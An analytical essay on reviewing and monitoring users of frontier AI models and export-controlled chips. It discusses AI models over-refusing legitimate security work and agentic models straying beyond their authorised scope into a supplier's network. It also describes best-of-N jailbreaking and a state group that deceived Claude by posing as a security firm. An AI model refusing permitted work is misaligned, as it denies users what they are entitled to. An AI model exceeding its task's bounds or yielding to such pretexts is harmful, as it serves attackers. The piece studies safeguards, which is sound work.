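A developer that reviews requests one at a time will miss some kinds of misuse. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which a user sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will get through.

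If a safeguard has an independent 99.5% chance of stopping each version of a request, someone who sends 500 versions has about a 92% chance of getting an answer, unless the developer notices the failed attempts and closes the account first.

Some misuse campaigns are harder to recognize because each request is ordinary. Aleah Houze, who leads product policy at OpenAI, described someone who asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, and in another about remote access or what security tools can detect (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026).

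Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has by default kept requests to Mythos-class models, including Fable, and the models' answers for 30 days. Automated systems search this data. Anthropic's staff cannot read it by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can in certain cases, such as when the systems flag something. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each time they read the data. After 30 days, Anthropic deletes the data unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

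Keeping records for 30 days is enough to catch someone who sends 500 versions of a request in an afternoon. A spy agency could spread its questions over several months, so that the early ones are deleted before the later ones are sent, although anything the systems flag stays on file longer.

### Misuse by people who passed the review

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish reports about accounts they have banned. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. But neither company seems to have published how many people it has approved for its cyber programs, how many of them it later cut off, or how often approved users misused its models. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether vetted users behave better than other users.

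The best-known case shows the kind of deception that verification programs face, though it did not involve one. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations and had succeeded in a few cases. The hackers told Claude they worked for a legitimate security company and were testing defenses. Claude had no evidence beyond that claim, whereas a verification program would have required some before unlocking anything. A state agency could probably produce that evidence, since it can set up a real security company with real employees.

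Anthropic detected the attacks through monitoring and, over about ten days, banned the accounts as it found them. Hackers who had first passed a review might have kept their access longer, because their work would have looked like the use Anthropic had approved.

Outsiders can also gain access through users who have passed review. Besides the group that reached Mythos Preview through a contractor, Anthropic has seen thieves misuse business customers' login credentials, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The company says such theft is hard to detect without monitoring for abnormal behavior.

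Even an honest user can cause a breach, because the newest models carry out long tasks on their own. The consultant may ask the model to test one hospital's network and find that it has entered a supplier's. OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards bring risks "whether from misuse or misalignment," and advises customers to run them in isolated systems and review risky actions before the model takes them. OpenAI does not set up these protections when it approves a customer. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the new specialist model as trained to stay within the limits that researchers set, which should help if the training works.

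### Honest users who get blocked

Many security workers have run into high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model the company had reserved for its most thoroughly vetted users, completed only 57.3% of advanced requests. OpenAI also says researchers complained about persistent refusals. The test does not show what share of the refusals were false, because some of the requests would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

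A few users have described their experiences publicly. These are anecdotes and say nothing about how common the problems are.

- Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude to find interesting patterns in the settings of a common programming tool. Anthropic's safeguards blocked the request and suggested applying to the Cyber Verification Program.
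- In a forum thread titled *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reported passing OpenAI's identity check several times and still being refused. Anthropic had approved the same person at once. OpenAI's support staff said they could neither explain the result nor change it, and that the program did not allow appeals.
- A customer who used Claude through Cursor, a programming tool, wrote in *Cyber blocks* that Anthropic had sent them to Cursor for approval. Cursor replied that it was still working on this.

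The second case is the most worrying, because the applicant seems to have had good evidence of identity but nobody who could review it. OpenAI now lets some applicants try again, but it still says that its support staff cannot override a decision or describe the checks behind it. Keeping the checks secret makes them harder to cheat, but it also prevents an honest applicant from correcting a mistake in them.

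OpenAI has found at least one technical fault in its verification process. It removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts, apologized, and told their owners to apply again. OpenAI did not say how many accounts were affected, or whether the fault had let in people who should have failed the check. Telling the owners to apply again suggests that this was at least possible.

Monitoring approved users produces false alarms, which can easily outnumber the correct ones. Suppose a program has 10,000 approved users, ten of whom misuse the service, and the monitor flags 90% of the bad users and 1% of the honest ones. It would flag nine bad users and about 100 honest ones. If the company suspended everyone flagged, more than 90% of the suspensions would be mistakes. A better initial review makes this ratio worse because it leaves fewer bad users to find. Human reviewers can sort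 the alarms, but they need to see what the users were doing.

### Customers who keep their own logs

Banks, hospitals and law firms often have legal reasons not to let a supplier keep their data. Many therefore buy AI services with zero data retention, under which the developer deletes each request after answering it. The developer can still check each request as it arrives, but its staff can't later read through a suspicious series of requests.

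In August 2026 Anthropic called its 30-day retention rule "essential" for detecting attacks that span many requests, and admitted that it could lose business if its competitors did not follow. Its competitors did not, and OpenAI announced a week later that it would keep offering zero retention for its strongest models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that some customers can now use Fable without retention for a limited time, until Anthropic can offer them a different system.

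Both companies have designed systems that search for patterns without showing the data to their own staff, but the systems differ in who learns about a problem.

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can store the logs in the customer's own cloud account. Automated systems search the logs, which no Anthropic employee has to review, and send any warnings to the customer. This suits a bank that wants to catch a thief using stolen credentials, because the bank's security team knows what each user should be doing. It would do little to stop misuse ordered by a company's own managers, since the warnings would go to them.

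OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, also alerts the customer, but OpenAI itself receives the type and severity of the problem and can act on it, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Customers who want to use GPT-6 Cyber with zero retention must use this system. OpenAI never sees the requests behind a warning unless the customer shares them, so it may have to decide whether to cut off a hospital knowing only that something looked like a serious cyberattack, when it could have been a security drill.

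OpenAI's arrangement seems better suited to stopping licensee misuse, because the suspected licensee does not make the decision. Neither company has published evidence of how much misuse its system finds.

### Access through another company

Many customers use a model through a cloud company or a software maker. That company may know the user better than the model's developer does, but it has less reason to ask questions.

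OpenAI and Anthropic decide who may join their cyber programs, even when customers come through another company. Customers who use Daybreak through Amazon's cloud need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI forbids them to resell their access or build it into products for outsiders. Cursor's customers apply to Anthropic, and Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards* says that Cursor is not a party to the agreement. Cursor also turns off zero data retention for these customers' requests under the program, as Anthropic requires, so buying through Cursor doesn't hide them.

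An honest reseller enforces such rules to keep its own access, but the resellers behind the 24,000 fraudulent Claude accounts had no such reason. A contractual ban on resale does not stop a company that lied to get its account, so the developer has to detect resale from the traffic, for example by noticing that one employee's account is active around the clock in several languages.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

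A company that rents out storage and computing power usually sees less of its customers' activity than a company that runs a model. It knows how much space a customer uses, where the data are stored and what the customer pays, but it normally promises not to open the files.

In August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military surveillance agency, had used Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

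Microsoft had reviewed the Israeli military's use of its technology a few months earlier. In May it said it had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza. That review addressed a somewhat different question, and Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. But Microsoft had examined the right customer and had not reported the surveillance.

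After the newspapers published their findings, Microsoft opened a second review with an outside law firm. The investigators examined Microsoft's own records, including accounts, internal documents and staff messages, but did not read the military's files. In September Brad Smith, the company's president, said the investigators had found evidence that supported parts of the reporting, including the Israeli defense ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled some services to a unit of the ministry.

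Some of the evidence was therefore in Microsoft's own files, and the company could have found it without breaking a promise of privacy. When a military surveillance agency rents storage for thousands of terabytes, its supplier has good reason to ask what it is storing. Microsoft seems either to have had nobody responsible for asking or to have accepted the answer.

The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, well before Microsoft acted. If so, Microsoft ended its own part in the surveillance, but the unit kept the recordings.

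### Claude in the Maven system

Anthropic knew even less about what the US military was doing with Claude. The software company Palantir supplies Maven, which helps the military choose targets. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war on Iran that began in February 2026, and it reportedly ran Claude at the time. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek in November 2026, press reports citing US officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

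Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one, according to The Next Web.

Claude's use in Maven would not necessarily have broken Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare either, since the ban may not cover a system in which a person approves each target. To enforce the ban, a supplier would need to know whether that person really considers each target or just clicks through a list. The judge in Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon noted that the company could not see this directly. Anthropic depends on the customer to investigate, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

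### The government's order of June 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw both, according to an October analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication. Anthropic suspended access and apologized to its customers. The models became available again on July 1. When Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls on Mythos 5, it said it had restored access for a set of US organizations, which were vetted partners.

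Fable 5 already had safeguards meant to make it suitable for public use, and most of its users were presumably doing ordinary work. For them, the order amounted to a 19-day false refusal, which Anthropic could not have prevented by reviewing individual customers more carefully.

An executive order that month also called for a broader, voluntary framework under which developers would give officials access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licensing requirement, but Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

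Shevlane suggested government standards as a remedy for the power that hosted models give to companies. Part of the appeal of such standards is that the public can see and debate them. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A developer's customers therefore could not check what the government required or why it might clear one organization before another.

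The June order worked quickly because Anthropic had kept the weights. If the company had published Mythos 5 for download on June 9, people around the world would probably have had copies by June 12, and the Commerce Department would have had no single company to call.

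## Measuring how much misuse a review prevents

Nobody, including the officials who run end-use reviews, has a reliable figure for how much misuse the reviews prevent. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General concluded in its 2026 audit of export controls on Russia and Belarus that BIS "has no real ability to measure" how much its end-use checks improve compliance. The best outside estimates, which concern AI chips, suggest that smugglers got several hundred thousand chips into China by the end of 2025, but that China still had much less computing power than it would probably have bought without controls.

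### Why prevented misuse is hard to count

To measure what a review prevents, a researcher has to compare the misuse that happened with the misuse that would have happened without the review. Nobody can observe the second amount. Leaving aside misuse that monitoring cuts short, the difference has two parts:

prevented misuse = D + C × (1 − s)

D is the number of people who give up a planned misuse because of the review. C is the number of would-be misusers the reviewers turn away, and s is the share of them who then get an equivalent technology elsewhere. A supplier's records contain none of these three numbers. The number of refused applicants isn't C, because some of them were honest.

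A review can prevent much less misuse if the people it refuses go elsewhere. If reviewers turn away 45 people who planned misuse and 30 of them find another supplier, the refusals have prevented only 15 cases. Language models are easy to get elsewhere because many are free to download, but the newest Nvidia chips are much harder to get.

Known failures are a poor guide to undetected ones because most involved misuse that left visible evidence, such as the race researchers' published papers and the sale listings for UK Biobank's data. Reviewers who study only the known cases may get better at catching careless people but not careful ones.

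### A worked example

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a technology and 50 of them intend to misuse it. The reviewers refuse 90% of the 50 and 5% of the 9,950 honest applicants. They approve five applicants who intend misuse. They refuse the other 45 along with about 498 honest applicants, so only about 8% of the refusals are correct.

The review reduced the share of people intending misuse from one in 200 applicants to about one in 1,900 of those admitted. Even so, most of the people it refused were honest. Honest applicants outnumber those intending misuse by 199 to one, so a small error rate among them produces more refusals than a high catch rate among the rest. A critic could cite the low share of correct refusals, a defender could cite the lower rate of intended misuse among those admitted, and they would reach opposite conclusions from accurate figures.

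The 90% catch rate is also optimistic if applicants prepare for the review. They can rent a real office, hire someone with a clean record and learn which answers the reviewers like. The next table shows the effect of lowering the catch rate while keeping the 5% rate of false refusals.

| Catch rate | Bad applicants refused | Bad applicants admitted | Share of refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
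| 90% | 45 | 5 | 8.3% |
| 60% | 30 | 20 | 5.7% |
| 20% | 10 | 40 | 2.0% |
| 5% | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 | 0.5% |

With a 5% catch rate, the reviewers refuse bad applicants no more often than good ones, so the review works no better than refusing applicants at random. The reviewers might not notice, because total refusals would have fallen only from about 543 to 500.

An average catch rate also doesn't show which applicants were approved. Suppose 45 of the 50 bad applicants are careless and five are well prepared, and the reviewers catch all the careless ones and none of the others. Their catch rate is still 90%. If a prepared applicant does as much harm as a careless one, the review has prevented 90% of the harm. If a prepared applicant does nine times as much, it has prevented half, and at 100 times as much, only 8%. A hundredfold difference is plausible when the careless applicants are small-time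 resellers and the prepared ones work for a weapons program.

A single bad applicant who gets approved can sometimes do all the damage, for example by leaking a model's weights. If there are 50 bad applicants and each has an independent 90% chance of being refused, the chance of stopping all of them is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. For an even chance of stopping all 50, reviewers would need a 98.6% chance of refusing each one.

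### What each kind of evidence can show

Covert tests are the only common evidence that directly estimates how often a review catches bad applications, but the samples are usually tiny. GAO's investigators submitted five fictitious applications for radioactive material licenses and got two. Even if those five were typical of all bad applications, the result would be consistent with anywhere from about 5% to 85% of bad applications getting a license. The tests also can't show how many real cheats the review deters or how many go elsewhere.

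Refusal counts are much weaker evidence. In the worked example, counting every refusal as a prevented misuse would give 12 times the actual number of bad applicants stopped. A review that deters cheats well will have fewer of them to refuse, so a falling count could mean the review is working better or worse.

Approval counts can also be misleading. Officials approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, but Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 H200s had entered the mainland by November. China's own import limits probably explain part of the gap.

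The share of inspections that fail depends on both how common cheating is and how well officials choose their targets. The almost 20% failure rate that BIS cited for its Russia and Belarus checks could mean that BIS chooses its targets well or that cheating is common. A low rate could result from poor targeting, or from buyers following the rules because they might be inspected. To tell which explanation is right, a researcher would need to know how officials picked each shipment, but the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that the specialists had not kept records of that analysis.

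Prosecutions provide the most detail about individual schemes, including dates, quantities and methods, and defendants can challenge the evidence. But prosecutions are a bad measure of trends because cases take years and their number depends on how many investigators there are. If BIS hires 300 more agents, prosecutions will probably rise even if smuggling falls.

Official reports mostly assess whether an agency did its job. GAO reported in December 2024 on how officials had written the advanced chip rules and what trouble companies had complying. *BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024), an audit by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, was designed to judge whether BIS's actions were adequate, not to estimate how much misuse they prevented.

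Estimates of total leakage cover everything that reached forbidden users, including through smugglers who never applied for a license. They come closest to measuring what the public cares about. But they involve a lot of guesswork, and they still need to be compared with what would have happened without controls.

### How many AI chips smugglers moved to China

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In 2023, the same researchers' middle estimate for 2024 was about 12,500, assuming a concerted smuggling effort.

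They could not count the chips directly, so they estimated the total from the number of sellers and how many chips each one sold. Journalists had found dozens of sellers in China, some offering a few chips and others thousands. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a later estimate by a research group, uses similar ranges of 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller each year. Middle values, such as 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each, give 120,000 chips. The lowest values give about 8,000 and the highest give 1.8 million. A computer draws values from such ranges many thousands of times and reports the spread of the results.

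Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips and servers. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. But some listings were probably fake, so the researchers treated them all mainly as evidence that a market existed.

Epoch AI's second method starts with the chip smuggling cases that prosecutors and journalists had alleged. The chips in these cases had about as much computing power as 282,000 H100s. Epoch then lowered this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumed that about 25% of smuggling had come to light, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%.

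This method gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and the count of sellers gave about 700,000. Epoch combined the two and estimated 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Much of that range comes from the detection rate, which nobody has measured for chips. Epoch based its figure partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Super Micro and Megaspeed also account for about 90% of the list of cases. The Megaspeed portion is based on roughly 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find in an audit in late 2025. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling, according to Grunewald. Epoch allowed for the possibility that none of these chips went to China.

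ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in a newsletter about China and technology, puts the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of about 194,000 to 1.3 million. The estimate is not very firm, since its author raised the figure for 2025 alone by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000, after a single indictment, the Super Micro case.

The three estimates are closer than one might expect, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, Epoch adapted part of the CNAS model, and all three used many of the same news reports.

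Customs records are a more independent check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Importers in China have less reason to hide the goods, because selling the banned chips is legal there. At the value Epoch AI gives for the Super Micro servers, the $3.2 billion gap would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents. That fits Epoch's total reasonably well, since the gap covers only the route through Malaysia. Some of the gap may not be smuggling, because countries often record goods in transit differently.

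Counts of documented cases are bound to be lower. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, counted only chips named in the records it could find from a six-month period, and said its findings almost certainly understate the total. Seizures are small too. According to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), in October 2026 Malaysia intercepted servers that the shippers had declared as electrical components. They were worth $12.2 million, about 0.4% of the gap in the customs records.

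Epoch's middle estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's AI computing power, which would be about a third of China's. Nvidia has called chip smuggling "a drop in the bucket," according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That may be fair for a company that sells worldwide, but smuggling on this scale would be a serious failure for controls aimed at China.

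### Whether leaky controls still limit quantity

ChinaTalk's author added up all the AI computing power that China could use, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

| Source | Middle estimate, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
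| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

The total is about 2.8 million, or roughly an eighth of the world's supply. By these figures, smugglers brought in about as much computing power as legal importers did. That would be a poor result for a customs service, but the controls still had some effect, because legal imports would have been larger without them.

Sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with US rules, give a rough idea of how much larger. According to Epoch AI, China imported almost $18 billion worth before the United States restricted the chip in April 2025. That money bought about 220,000 H100-equivalents. At $25,000 per H100, the price implied by some of Epoch's cases, it would have bought about 720,000. Having to buy the weaker chip left Chinese companies with about 500,000 fewer H100-equivalents, roughly as many as smugglers are thought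 to have brought in. The comparison exaggerates the loss, because the H20 is better at running finished models than its rating suggests. But it also leaves out any extra money the companies would have spent if better chips had been on sale.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, argues that the controls on buying chips seem to be working overall, since China is projected to own less than 5% as much computing power as the United States in 2026. She also estimates that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could increase China's computing power by more than 60%.

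Renting chips abroad is an example of refused buyers going elsewhere. OODA Loop's *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report in which people in the industry said smuggling had become harder, partly because of US pressure. Chinese engineers were flying hard drives full of data to countries where they could use Nvidia chips legally. Part of the pressure's effect was therefore to move the work to another country. This may still benefit the United States, because a data center in Malaysia can cut off a customer's access to the chips, which a smuggler can't do after selling them.

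These figures cover the chip controls as a whole, and much of that system worked like a ban. Refusing the best chips to nearly everyone in China takes little judgment. Judgment matters more for buyers in places such as Malaysia and Thailand, and smugglers got many of their chips through such buyers. The limit on quantity is therefore better evidence that the ban worked than that case-by-case review did.

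### The cost to smugglers and to honest applicants

The best argument for reviews is that they can be useful without stopping every cheat. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips resell for 1.5 to 2 times the normal price, so buyers get a third to a half fewer chips for the same money. They may also have to do without Nvidia's repairs and support. When asked about financing in a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder said that money "has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on shipments of advanced chips.

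The evidence on price and delay is mixed. Grunewald and Fist report that smuggled chips in 2024 cost little more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks. But one of their cases, a $120 million order for servers with about 2,400 H100s, works out to $50,000 per chip, twice the $25,000 in Epoch's data.

In one case, a Malaysian broker reportedly helped a Chinese buyer set up a shell company with its own website and email address, then rented space in a data center so that any Nvidia inspectors would see the chips installed. The buyer would not have needed to do this without a review. But the deception reportedly worked, and a shell company costs only a few thousand dollars. Grunewald and Fist estimate that the profits from three large smuggling cases in 2024 exceeded BIS's $55 million enforcement budget for that year.

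The best argument against reviews is that they burden honest applicants for no benefit, while a professional smuggler can treat the checks as a routine part of doing business. In the worked example, if each of the 10,000 applicants spends ten hours on the forms, that adds up to 100,000 hours, or about 2,200 for each of the 45 cheats refused. If 30 of those cheats find another supplier, the reviewers turn away about 33 honest people for each misuse they prevent by refusal.

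Whether a review is worth these delays depends mostly on the harm it prevents. Delaying thirty-three laboratories is reasonable if it stops one person who wants to spread a dangerous virus, but probably not if it stops one who wants to write spam. Deterrence would reduce the number of laboratories delayed for each misuse prevented, but nobody knows by how much.

Appeals can reduce the number of honest applicants refused, at the risk of admitting more bad ones. If a second reviewer looks at every refusal and clears 80% of the honest applicants but also 10% of the bad ones, the number of honest people refused falls from about 498 to 100, and the number of bad applicants admitted rises from five to nine or ten. That trade is worth making for most software, but not for a virus.

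I find the case for reviews strongest where a misuser needs a lot of something that few companies can make.

Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of chips, so a review that halves the number a smuggler gets seriously hinders the smuggler's plans. But someone who wants a genetic dataset or a model's weights needs only one copy, so halving the number of copies in the wrong hands may prevent very little misuse.

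### Better studies

BIS could estimate how common problems are, and how well it targets inspections, by choosing some inspections at random. Suppose it set aside 200 of its almost 1,800 yearly visits for randomly chosen shipments of advanced chips and found problems in ten. The failure rate for all such shipments would then be about 5%, with a plausible range of 2% to 9%. If visits chosen by specialists found problems in 20% of shipments of the same kind of goods, they would be about four times as likely as random visits to find a problem.

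Random visits would take inspectors away from more suspicious buyers, which is a real drawback for a small agency. They would also miss any deception good enough to fool the inspector, so the 5% would be a minimum. But tax authorities accept similar drawbacks when they audit some returns at random, because otherwise they would learn only about the kinds of evasion they already suspect.

An AI developer could measure the first stage of its review by hiring testers to send 100 false applications to its trusted access program, half of them crude and half carefully prepared. If ten got through, the true pass rate for applications like these would probably be between 5% and 18%, a much narrower range than GAO's five applications allow. Comparing the two halves would show how much preparation helps. The developer could also ask real security researchers to apply and record how many its reviewers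 wrongly refused. A government agency could do the same, as long as the testers canceled each order before anything dangerous shipped.

Publishing totals would take even less effort. A supplier could report how many people applied, how many it approved and refused, how many refusals it reversed on appeal, and how many approved users it later caught misusing the technology. Giving these figures by year of approval would let outsiders see whether a stricter review led to fewer violations. None of this would reveal how the checks work. The *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026*, a U.S. House bill, would require the State Department's intelligence bureau to report on the effects of the chip controls on China.

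Better records would help with chips in particular. Grunewald and Fist propose that companies notify BIS whenever they export, reexport or transfer ownership of a controlled chip. Officials could compare these notices with location checks and count the missing chips. They could also compare a buyer's orders with the electricity available to it. Grunewald points out that the servers reportedly sent to a Bangkok company in the Super Micro case would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred.

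Researchers could also study the November 2026 rule, which introduced license requirements for chip shipments to five countries at once. They could compare shipments to those countries before and after the rule with shipments to similar countries it does not cover. A fall in shipments to Malaysia and a matching rise in shipments to Vietnam would suggest that smugglers had only changed their route.

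Prices could help show whether fewer restricted chips were getting through overall. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* reports that Chinese companies advertise restricted chips openly on their websites and in catalogs, so a researcher could record the asking prices every week. If prices rose in China after the rule and stayed flat elsewhere, smugglers were probably finding it harder to get chips, although a jump in Chinese demand could have the same effect.
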